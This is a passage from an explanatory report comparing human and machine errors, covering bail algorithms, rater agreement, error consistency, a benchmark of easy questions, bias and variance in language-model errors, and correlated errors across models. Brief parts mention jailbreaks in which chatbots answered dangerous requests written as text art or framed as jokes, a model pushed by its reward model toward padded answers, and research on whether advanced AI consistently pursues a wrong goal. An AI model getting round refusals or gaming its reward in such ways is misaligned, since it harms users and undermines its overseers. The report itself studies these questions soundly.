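Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of those 700 miss court or commit a crime. If the judges had released everybody, the total would have been between 140 and 440, depending on what the other 300 did. If an algorithm would release a different 700 people, these records can't show exactly how many of them would miss court or commit a crime, because the judges jailed some of them.

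If they had been released, jailed defendants might have behaved differently from released ones with the same age, charge and criminal record. A judge also sees things that the file leaves out, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and may have jailed one defendant and released another with a similar file because of them. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in the missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. When judges know more than the records show, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a range for an algorithm's performance, as in the example above, and gives a single figure only under further assumptions.

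### Using lenient judges to test an algorithm

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) partly addresses the problem by using differences in leniency between judges. In its data, cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges had similar defendants on average. The lenient judges' records therefore contain outcomes for people whom the strict judges would have jailed.

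Suppose two judges each get 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 fail by missing court or reoffending. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 150 fail. The algorithm then picks the 100 people it considers riskiest from the lenient judge's 900. Because the lenient judge released them all, the records show how many failed. If 60 did, jailing those 100 would have left 120 failures among 800 released people, compared with the strict judge's 150. Both release 800 people, so the algorithm's lower failure count doesn't come from jailing more of them. Its 100 extra detentions would have prevented 60 failures, twice as many as the 30 prevented by the strict judge's.

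This calculation tests the algorithm only as an addition to a lenient judge, who has already jailed 100 people based on what was visible in court. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues also had to fill in outcomes for jailed defendants. They tried a range of assumptions for those whom even the most lenient judges had jailed.

In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, but every category fell, including violent crime. The algorithm could achieve this while also reducing racial disparities.

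The judges' mistakes followed a pattern. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%, and the stricter judges jailed extra people from across the range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and treat low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous. A model that only imitated the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it applied their habits more consistently.

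### Objections to the bail study

Some defendants may have no realistic chance of release under any judge. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of offenders who are ineligible for bail. The data contain no outcomes for such people, no matter how many lenient judges are included.

Judges may also want something other than what the algorithm predicts. The law in this case required judges to consider only how defendants would behave after release, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 reanalysis of the same data by Rambachan, who made weaker assumptions about the judges' aims and still found that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm take over the decisions where such mistakes occurred was an improvement, but whether it should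 replace all of the judges' decisions depended on how one weighed crime against detention. The evidence that many judges predict badly is therefore stronger than the evidence that an algorithm should decide every case.

The outcomes are also imperfect. Arrests depend partly on where the police look, and many crimes never come to their attention. Missed court dates are more reliable because the court records them. Judges also have options between release and jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge may set an amount of money, which the defendant either pays or doesn't.

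A simulation can't show how well a particular tool works in a courtroom either. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data from an experiment with 1,891 cases in Wisconsin in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* In a random half of the cases, the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a simple score based on age and criminal history. The judge then either demanded cash bail or released the defendant on a promise to return.

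Random assignment deals with the missing outcomes through a piece of algebra. Let T be the number of people in each group who would misbehave if released without bail, which is about the same in both groups. Let D be the number who get cash bail and m the number released without it who misbehave. The judge has correctly demanded bail from T − m people, so the number of needless demands is

D − (T − m) = D − T + m

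Nobody knows T, but it cancels when one group's figure is subtracted from the other's. If judges who see the score demand bail ten more times and miss five fewer people who misbehave, they make 10 − 5 = 5 more needless demands. These offset the five fewer misses, so the total number of errors is unchanged.

In the experiment, the score didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions. Because no cases were decided by the score alone, Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for its errors. Even within that range, following the score would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge required. When the judge decided without seeing the score, following it would have meant requiring bail in 20.7% of cases where the judge didn't, and the reverse happened in 9.4%. These findings don't contradict those of Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared a more complex algorithm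 with other judges.

Whether an algorithm outperforms judges also depends on which judges it is compared with, even within the same courts. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and most did no better than chance, but the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness.

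### When there is no agreed answer

Competent people disagree about some questions, such as whether a chatbot's reply respects the user's independence, and no later event reveals the right answer. Low agreement can mean that the question is badly framed, as *HUME* found for several of its tasks, so researchers should check the wording before treating disagreement as error.

If sensible people still disagree, a researcher can test whether the machine agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people rated 168 images. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged 0.53 between pairs of people and ranged from 0.53 to 0.58 between an AI grader and each person. By this measure, the grader agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

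Some machines agree with the average opinion better than individuals do. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers rated 900 chatbot replies. OpenAI's o3 had an agreement score of 0.58 with the workers' average rating, while individual workers averaged 0.32 with the average of the others. This may be partly because individual workers are inconsistent or hurried. The comparison also slightly favors the machine, because the average it is compared with includes one more person and is therefore a little steadier. Agreement with the average doesn't show that the machine is right, because a machine that shares a common prejudice will also score well.

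### Equal error rates, unequal harm

A count of errors treats them all alike. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that if fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a program that always predicts "won't reoffend" is right more than 95% of the time, though it never identifies a single offender. A fairer total multiplies each kind of error by the harm it does, which is M for a miss and F for a false alarm, as at the junction:

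total cost = misses × M + false alarms × F

Suppose a human judge and a program each decide 1,000 bail cases, and that releasing someone who then commits a crime is three times as harmful as needlessly jailing someone. With F = 1 and M = 3, the results might be:

| | Wrongly released | Wrongly jailed | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 60 | 100 | 160 | 280 |
| Program | 110 | 20 | 130 | 350 |

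The program makes 30 fewer errors but does 25% more harm, a result that depends on how each kind of error is weighted. Its 50 extra wrongful releases offset its 80 fewer wrongful detentions when M, the harm of a wrongful release, is 1.6 (80/50) times F, the harm of a wrongful detention. If M is lower than that, the program does less harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest reporting results for a range of weights, so that readers can see where the preferred system changes and where the data are too weak to decide.

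Correct decisions can also do harm, since jailing someone who would have fled still takes away their freedom before trial. An analyst who leaves out this harm will make the stricter system look better than it is.

Harm may also fall unevenly on different people. A 5% error rate could mean 5% for everyone, or 1% for four fifths of the population and 21% for the remaining fifth. Breaking down the errors by group reveals the difference, but an imperfect system usually can't treat groups equally by every measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that when groups reoffend at different rates, a program generally can't give a "high risk" label the same meaning in each group and also have the same rates of misses and false alarms. Human judges face the same constraint, so checking only the program for unequal errors doesn't show that the judges are fairer.

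## Do machines and people go wrong on the same cases?

A person and a machine can have the same error rate but go wrong on entirely different cases. Schneier and Sanders argued in January 2025 that people and AI systems differ in this way. They wrote that someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, but that a language model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to say that cabbages eat goats.

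Data can now test both parts of the claim that a model's errors are scattered across topics and come without signs of ignorance. If both are true, people will have trouble guessing where a model will fail, and those who design checks around human mistakes will look in the wrong places. Later evidence suggests that models' errors do cluster, but often on tasks people find easy.

### Measuring shared errors

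Suppose two judges each get 90 of the same 100 cases right. They will agree often simply because both are usually right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will match on 82%. Error consistency measures how far the real figure departs from the expected one:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

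This is the kappa that researchers use for agreement between raters, except that two judges now "agree" on a case when both are right or both are wrong. For the two judges above, it depends only on how many of their ten mistakes they share:

| Shared mistakes | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 |
| 1 | 82% | 0 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 |

Shared mistakes matter when one judge checks the other. When both judges get a yes-or-no question wrong, they give the same answer, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error. Both are wrong in one case in 100 if their mistakes are unrelated, but in five cases in 100 if κ is 0.44.

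Kappa also depends on how accurate each judge is. Suppose one judge gets 98 of 100 cases right and the other gets 80. Even if the second judge also gets wrong both of the cases the first judge missed, the two are both right or both wrong on only 82% of cases. Chance would give 78.8%, so kappa is only 0.15. A very accurate machine can therefore have a low kappa with people even if people also make every mistake it makes.

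### Misread pictures

In the LAION-C experiment with artificially distorted pictures, Li and colleagues report an error consistency between models and students of 0.15 to 0.45, though elsewhere in the paper they give the range as 0 to 0.4. If two judges each got 90 out of 100 pictures right, an error consistency of 0.15 to 0.45 would mean that they shared between two and five of their ten mistakes. Earlier researchers had found similar values for older models on other pictures. The newer models were far more accurate than the older ones, but their mistakes were no more similar to people's.

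We can't easily judge how low these values are without knowing how consistently people fail on the same pictures as one another. LAION-C can't show that, because it has only one human answer per picture. In March 2026, Xu and colleagues used an older collection of distorted pictures, which several people had judged under each condition. Using their human-based scale of difficulty, they compared people with 31 vision models on pictures that people found about equally hard. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with one another.

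Agreement changed with difficulty. People tended to fail on the same moderately hard pictures, probably because of the pictures more than the viewers. Models failed on a different set. But when a model and a person both got a picture wrong, several models chose the same wrong label as the person almost as often as a second person would have. A slightly degraded picture can suggest the same wrong object to a network and a person.

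People's mistakes varied more from viewer to viewer on harder pictures, and their agreement disappeared when nobody could recognise anything. A low κ between a person and a machine on nearly unrecognisable pictures is therefore weak evidence that they see differently. Xu and colleagues left such pictures out of their comparison of models for this reason.

Greater accuracy didn't make the models' mistakes more human-like. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, were often more accurate than the older convolutional networks on clear pictures, but their mistakes were less human-like on moderately hard pictures and more human-like on very hard ones. Models trained on pictures together with text resembled people most consistently across both levels of difficulty.

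### An exam of easy questions

On 24 November 2026, Google launched *Humanity's First Exam*, which covers current chatbots, unlike the picture studies above. Kelly (2026) explains in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that the exam aims to test how reliable language models are, mainly by measuring whether a model gets easy questions right every time. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

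The Google team began with popular social-media posts about elementary mistakes by new models. From these and other sources they collected 500 trial questions, which they used to list 23 basic skills. They then wrote new questions that each tested one skill. Each question had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to answer it incorrectly.

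This produced 321 questions. For each one, the team tried to write four variants that changed details such as names, word order or layout. A variant qualified only if at least one model in a slightly larger panel got it wrong. The team wrote four qualifying variants for 315 of the questions.

Four people then answered each original question on their own, with pen and paper or a plain notepad but no calculator, web search or AI. The typical question took them a minute and a half. The team discarded 64 questions that too few people had solved, and another 115 after checking for ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and similar faults. It also dropped one variant of each remaining question. The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The team gave it to 18 models, 16 of which came out after the questions were written.

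People did worst on questions about mathematics and symbols (76%) and about reasoning and language (77%), and best on questions about pictures (84%). The order was reversed for the models, which averaged 98% on mathematics and symbols and 83% on pictures. The human and model percentages aren't comparable, because the human figures cover all 315 original questions and the models' figures cover only the 136 that remained. But the order of difficulty was also reversed for the five models that the team had tried on all 315.

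The reversal holds for narrower skills too. Across the 19 skills with at least five original questions, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean that people and models ranked the skills in exactly opposite orders of accuracy. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest skills for people and among the hardest for models.

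Most of people's mistakes were slips rather than signs of a faulty question. When asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty. Three of four also left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence, a task that a program a few lines long could do perfectly.

### What the models got wrong

About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, although only 58% of the questions contain one. The models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, contributed to about one in six wrong answers. In a further 8%, the models solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the changed detail.

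In 40% of failures, including 173 of the 303 counting errors, the model was off by one or had a single element wrong. Counting eleven keys instead of twelve looks much more like a human slip than claiming that cabbages eat goats. Some of the smallest models' failures were odder, including 42 cases where the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

These labels are approximate. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, assigned them after reading one failed answer for each combination of question and model. A second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases and found almost the same share of visual errors, but it counted only 32% of failures as near misses.

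The results suggest that AI errors cluster by topic. Models did worse on questions that involved counting objects in a picture than on logic puzzles, for example. Within a skill, however, the errors were more scattered. When one of the twelve best models failed one of four similar questions, it usually got the other three right on every attempt, and failing one version only weakly predicted failing another. A person who can't do one calculus problem would probably struggle with a reworded version, but people answered only the original questions, so the exam didn't test whether they are more consistent than models.

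The evidence is also mixed on whether models show it when they don't know the answer. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Models declined to give any definite answer in only 4% of failures. But nobody counted how often the same models hedge when they are right, and hedging is a useful warning only if it is more common in wrong answers.

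### How the choice of questions affects the result

The exam's most important limit is that it contains only questions written to make models fail, so its results exaggerate how often models fail on ordinary questions.

Choosing questions that models get wrong may have produced part of the reversed order of difficulty. Models rarely fail at simple logic, so a logic question that a model gets wrong has to be long or fiddly, and a person with pen and paper will also find it hard. Models miscount fairly often, so a counting question can be as simple as a plain picture of some mugs, which people find easy. People would then score lowest in the areas where models are strongest, even if they found ordinary logic and counting equally easy. Researchers would need questions chosen without looking at models' answers to find out how much of the −0.64 comes from this effect.

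Comparing questions within the finished exam avoids some of this problem. The models averaged 89% on original questions that all four people had solved and 93% on those that three had solved, so the questions that were easier for people were no easier for the models. This is weak evidence, though, because the team had already removed every question that most people found hard. The remaining questions vary so little in difficulty for people that even a real relationship would be hard to see.

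### Everyday reasoning

Two other studies from 2026 found more resemblance between people and models. Both concern reasoning, and neither chose its questions for defeating models.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short stories with a missing word and two options for it. In one story, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup should get colder, since it isn't on the stove, but both people and models often chose "warmer". Both groups did well when the soup was on the stove. Overall, people chose correctly 71% of the time.

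Details that shouldn't matter affected both people and models. A city or a painting to the north stays to the north when Ali turns around, but both did better with the city. In a follow-up, 79% of people realised that coffee on the table would get colder when Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% realised the same about stew. People tended to repeat their mistakes when asked again, so carelessness doesn't explain the mistakes.

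Gemma 4 12B, a small model from Google, gave the answers that best fitted people's. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, its performance had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy. That figure overstates how well models in general match people, because it comes from the best match among many. The correlation was lower for finer comparisons, at 0.40 among stories that differed only in an irrelevant object, such as coffee or stew.

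Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models for the source of this similarity. They examined attention heads, components that pass information between the words of a text. They changed a word that affects the answer, such as "north" to "south", and recorded which heads most influenced the model's response. Then they did the same with a word that shouldn't affect the answer, such as "painting" to "mountain". Switching off the heads that responded to irrelevant content made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off those that responded to the relevant relation had less effect than switching off heads at random. The similarity seems to come from the models' sensitivity to familiar details, though the experiment can't show that human brains work the same way.

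Some of the "errors" may also be sensible readings of odd stories. A cooperative listener, in Grice's sense, would assume that the storyteller mentions the stove because it affects the soup. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the questions are somewhat ambiguous, and they asked only which answer was more likely. If people and models both fill a gap in the story, their agreement is better evidence that they interpret stories in similar ways than that they make the same mistakes in reasoning.

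The strongest models tested, DeepSeek-R1 (90% correct) and GPT-5.2 (87%), matched people's answers less closely because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

### Wrong rules for grid puzzles

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked more closely at the wrong answers themselves. They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. A common mistake is to colour the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

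To reconstruct such wrong rules automatically, the team started with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. They had a language model change a few lines, ran the changed program, and kept it only if it gave the same wrong answer as a person or machine had. This method reproduced 49% of people's errors and 51–63% of errors by two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. The team ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort.

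The reconstructed rules of both people and models tended to be simpler than the correct one or to fit only some of the examples. The most common fault for both was tying the answer to the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape. This accounted for about 45% of the human errors that the team could reconstruct and between 43% and 64% of the models'. When GPT-OSS-120B used less reasoning effort, its wrong rules became even simpler.

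Needless arithmetic, such as doubling a number, appeared in about 5% of human errors and 10–16% of the models'. People more often skipped a single drawing or colouring step (about 12%, against 2–9%). The main difference was that people and models failed on largely different puzzles, even though they made some of the same types of mistake. The correlation between people's success rate on each puzzle and a model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, lower than the correlations between models.

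LeGris and colleagues also trained software to tell human errors from machine errors by their reconstructed rules. It did better than chance overall, but not reliably so for the two model settings that were more accurate than people. Studdiford and Lupyan found that the most accurate models were the least human-like, but they made a different comparison. They included questions that a model got right and people got wrong, which necessarily count as mismatches, whereas LeGris and colleagues gave their software only wrong answers. A strong model may therefore make fewer of the mistakes people make, but still make human-looking mistakes when it fails.

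The method left about half of the errors unexplained. It could shorten programs but not lengthen them, so it probably missed errors in which people or models invented rules that were too complicated. Language models from one family both proposed and classified the programs. The two models tested are well behind the leading ones, which now solve nearly all of these puzzles.

### When to expect the same mistakes

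People and machines should both fail when a case is misleading or lacks the necessary information. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues, 2026) compared how well three professional jury consultants and simple statistical models predicted mock jurors' verdicts in an employment case from the same questionnaires. On 137 jurors, the consultants' majority vote was right 69% of the time and the best model was right 82% of the time. The model was right and the consultants wrong on 21 jurors, while the reverse happened on four.

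These figures imply that the consultants were also wrong on 21 of the 25 jurors the model misjudged. If the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, only about eight would have overlapped, so κ is about 0.52. Some jurors probably voted differently from what their questionnaires suggested, and no person or model could have predicted that from the questionnaires alone.

Models are also likely to make the same errors as people when they have learned a human habit from human writing. Schneier and Sanders themselves mention several possible cases. Small changes of wording can alter a model's answer, as they do in opinion polls, and models seem to favour familiar place names even when the question concerns more exotic ones. Some of the tricks that make a chatbot break its rules, such as claiming to be joking, resemble tricks that work on people. Too little effort can also lead people and models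 to similar errors, because a solver that stops early will often stop at a rule that is too simple.

People and machines are less likely to make the same mistakes when success depends on abilities they don't share. A person sees almost effortlessly that one key lies behind another but easily loses track of a long chain of deductions. Current models often have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Inputs that would never fool a person can also fool a model. Schneier and Sanders describe chatbots that refused dangerous requests in ordinary text but answered them when the words were drawn as pictures made of typed characters.

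## Do machine errors vary or repeat, and do human errors?

Rerunning a model that got a case wrong helps only if the error varies from run to run. Likewise, a second doctor or judge can correct a mistake only if they don't make it too.

### Bias squared plus variance

Bias and noise, which the bathroom scale illustrated, add up exactly to the total error if one measures error by its average square:

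average squared error = bias² + variance

Variance measures noise. It is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean.

Suppose a car repair will cost £100, and a program estimates the cost four times, giving £104, £108, £112 and £116. The mean is £110, so the bias is 10 and its square is 100. The estimates lie 6, 2, 2 and 6 pounds from their mean, so the variance is (36 + 4 + 4 + 36) / 4 = 20. The squared bias and the variance add up to 120, which is also the average of the four squared errors (16, 64, 144 and 256).

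A second program gives £86, £98, £102 and £114. The mean of these estimates is right, so the bias is zero and the mean squared error of 100 is all variance. The two programs are about equally inaccurate on a single try, but averaging each program's four estimates removes all of the second program's error and leaves the first program £10 too high.

A model's error on a multiple-choice question is biased if the model picks the same wrong option every time, and noisy if its choice varies between attempts.

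### How much of a language model's error is noise?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split language models' errors this way in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether advanced AI is more likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently, which would appear as bias, or to fail erratically, which would appear as variance. Their main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of error due to variance. It would be 17% (20/120) for the first repair program and 100% for the second.

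Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. In most tests, each model answered every question at least 30 times.

The share of error due to variance rose with the length of the model's reasoning or, in the software repairs, with the number of actions it took. Harder questions usually take longer, so the team also compared runs on the same question. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half of the runs than in the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. But a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered this share for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because it lets models catch more of their own mistakes.

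Larger models made fewer errors overall, but size had a mixed effect on the share of error due to variance. Among the Qwen3 models, that share fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. On the hardest questions, bias shrank faster than variance as the models grew, so more of the remaining error was random. The same happened in a toy experiment where networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve.

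The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question. As the formula predicts, averaging reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged and didn't change bias. An agent that acts in the world can rarely use this remedy, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

### Objections to the "hot mess"

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that their measure of incoherence, the share of error due to variance, doesn't show how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost wholly "incoherent" even though it would hardly ever go wrong. By the same measure, a rock would count as perfectly coherent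 because it always does the same thing.

RobertM also considers the evidence on size weaker than the paper's summary implies. In another family of models, Gemma 3, the variance share fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein and his co-authors replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word for the consistency of errors across samples, and that some of their writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligent systems. Sohl-Dickstein still expects measurements of this kind to predict the errors of such systems better than thought experiments do.

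The finding about longer reasoning also has another possible explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument can make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while a long one can do this for almost any of them. Longer runs would then produce more varied answers because of how the questions are built, whatever the model. Comparing runs on the same question doesn't rule this out.

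The result also applies only to tasks with a clear right answer, where training had not rewarded the wrong thing. When training has rewarded the wrong thing, Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate as models improve. For example, a reward model's preference for padded answers pushes the chatbot toward padding on every run, so averaging several of the chatbot's answers wouldn't remove the error.

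### Repeated runs on easy questions

On short, simple questions, the best current models mostly repeat their errors. *Humanity's First Exam* groups its elementary questions into families of four variants and gave each model six tries at every question. It then used the results to calculate how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). The actual figure was 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

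| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The chance that four tries at one question produce a mix of right and wrong answers is 0.4% for Astra and 31% for Flash-Lite (the second column of percentages minus the third), so the weaker models are far more erratic. When Astra gets a question wrong, the next three tries also all fail more than nine times in ten, compared with only about half the time for Flash-Lite. Even Flash-Lite has persistent weaknesses, though, because if its errors were independent, it would have had a perfect family only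 0.2% of the time.

With its reasoning turned down, Astra was right on 94.9% of single tries, but it still got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries. Extra reasoning removed most of its random slips but almost none of its repeated errors, probably because many of the repeated errors are visual. Increasing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort raised its 16-answer score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on pictures.

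These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues, who also found that larger models became less random on easy questions. But these results come from questions chosen because some model had failed them, so the balance between slips and lasting weaknesses may differ in ordinary use. There is also no comparable human figure, because each person answered each question only once.

### Noise in human judgement

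Researchers measure human noise with a "noise audit", in which several professionals judge the same case separately. According to the blogger Jason Collins, the usual score is the difference between two judgements divided by their average, taken over all pairs of judges.

In the best-known audit, 48 underwriters at an insurance company priced the same risks. Executives expected differences of about 10%, but Insurance Thought Leadership's *our big problem noise* reports a typical difference of 55%. One underwriter might ask for $9,500 a year and another $16,700, a difference of $7,200 on an average of $13,100. The company's claims adjusters differed by 43% on identical claims, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. The same researchers asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected between experts, and the median answer was again 10%.

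Judges differ just as widely. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by three and a half years on average.

Many such studies use invented cases, which may exaggerate the noise. Busy judges may not pay much attention to hypothetical crimes, according to a University of Cambridge article on the doctoral research of a student named Uhl, and their inattention could look like inconsistency. Inattention is a less likely explanation for the results of a Polish examination for future judges. The 232 candidates had six and a half hours to study the same court file of more than 100 pages, and their careers depended on the result. For the same defendant, some proposed a small fine and others a long prison term.

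Noise between people has two parts. One judge may be harsher than colleagues in every case ("level noise"), while another may be harsher only towards certain defendants, such as fraudsters ("pattern noise"). One person may also judge the same case differently on different days ("occasion noise"). Kahneman and colleagues report that professionals often contradict their own earlier judgement when given the same data again. Replacing a panel with a single judge would therefore remove the disagreement between judges but leave the occasion noise.

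Language models that grade other models' work have the same kinds of noise. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), three models from different laboratories each scored 1,200 chatbot replies three times. Differences between the replies explained 67% of the variation in scores, and the rest was noise. About half of that noise came from differences between the graders, and 46% came from rerunning the same grader. Averaging three scores from one model, a common precaution, can reduce only the noise from rerunning.

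Both people and models disagree most where the categories are unclear. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had four language models classify statements. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.92 to 0.99 between pairs of models on clear cases, but only 0.20 to 0.50 on regulatory text. The paper compares this with field trials of the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, whose criteria were written to make diagnosis consistent. In those trials, kappa between clinicians was 0.20 to 0.39 for six diagnoses and below 0.20 for three.

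Models can also reproduce a human inconsistency. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), physicians and psychologists assessed the same people with developmental disorders. The two professions rated the people's level of functioning similarly, but psychologists more often concluded that these people needed long-term support. The experts' decisions about support didn't rise and fall with their own ratings of functioning, although one would expect them to. The models' decisions didn't either, and they resembled the physicians' decisions.

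### Experts and formulas

A simple formula always gives the same answer to the same inputs, so it has no occasion noise. This helps to explain what the psychologist Paul Meehl found in 1954 when he compared experts' predictions of outcomes such as students' grades and prisoners' behaviour on parole with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas usually did as well as the experts or better. Kahneman and colleagues also conclude that rules and algorithms are often more accurate than people, and they attribute much of the advantage to freedom from noise.

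The bias-variance formula shows how a cruder method can be more accurate. Suppose surveyors value a house £2,000 too high on average, with a standard deviation of £5,000. In thousands of pounds, their average squared error is 2² + 5² = 29. A pricing formula that ignores the condition of the kitchen always values the house £4,000 too high, so its squared error is 4² = 16, lower than a single surveyor's despite twice the bias. Averaging the valuations of three surveyors working separately would be more accurate still, because it cuts the variance to a third and brings the average squared error down to 4 + 25/3, or about 12.

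Freedom from noise may also explain why, in the bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, the model that imitated the judges outdid them.

One reply from defenders of expert judgement is that a formula uses only its inputs. Meehl gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula will predict that he goes this week too, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict better. The point is sound, but people too often think they have found such an exception, as did most of the judges who overrode the bail algorithm in the study by Angelova and colleagues.

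Experts also do much of the work needed before a formula can be used, such as deciding which facts matter, getting a frightened witness to talk, or noticing that a document is missing. A comparison that gives the expert and the formula the same prepared file doesn't test this work, so it is much weaker evidence about who should gather the facts than about who should combine them.

A more general reply is that a flawed formula makes the same mistake in every court that uses it, while a harsh judge affects only the cases in one courtroom and a colleague may be lenient. Kahneman and colleagues accept that eliminating noise entirely is not always a reasonable goal. The case for formulas also doesn't automatically apply to language models, which can give different answers to the same question, as the repeated runs show.

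### Different models, same mistakes

One remedy for a model that repeats its errors is to ask a different model. How well this works depends on whether the second model fails on the same cases and gives the same wrong answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would have produced 33%. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually more options per question, two wrong models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

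Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A second opinion from another leading company's model may therefore add less than it seems to. Some similarities had no obvious cause. For example, one model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection between them.

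Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another's answers. If the grading model makes the same error, it will count the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

The newest models still fail some of the same questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant of one spatial question. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 tries, but gave a total of 11 wrong answers on the other three variants in its family. Across families that at least three models failed, the hardest variant accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a variant at random.

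### What correlated errors do to an average

Averaging several forecasts works well when their errors are independent and poorly when they aren't. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error, as a share of one forecaster's, is

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

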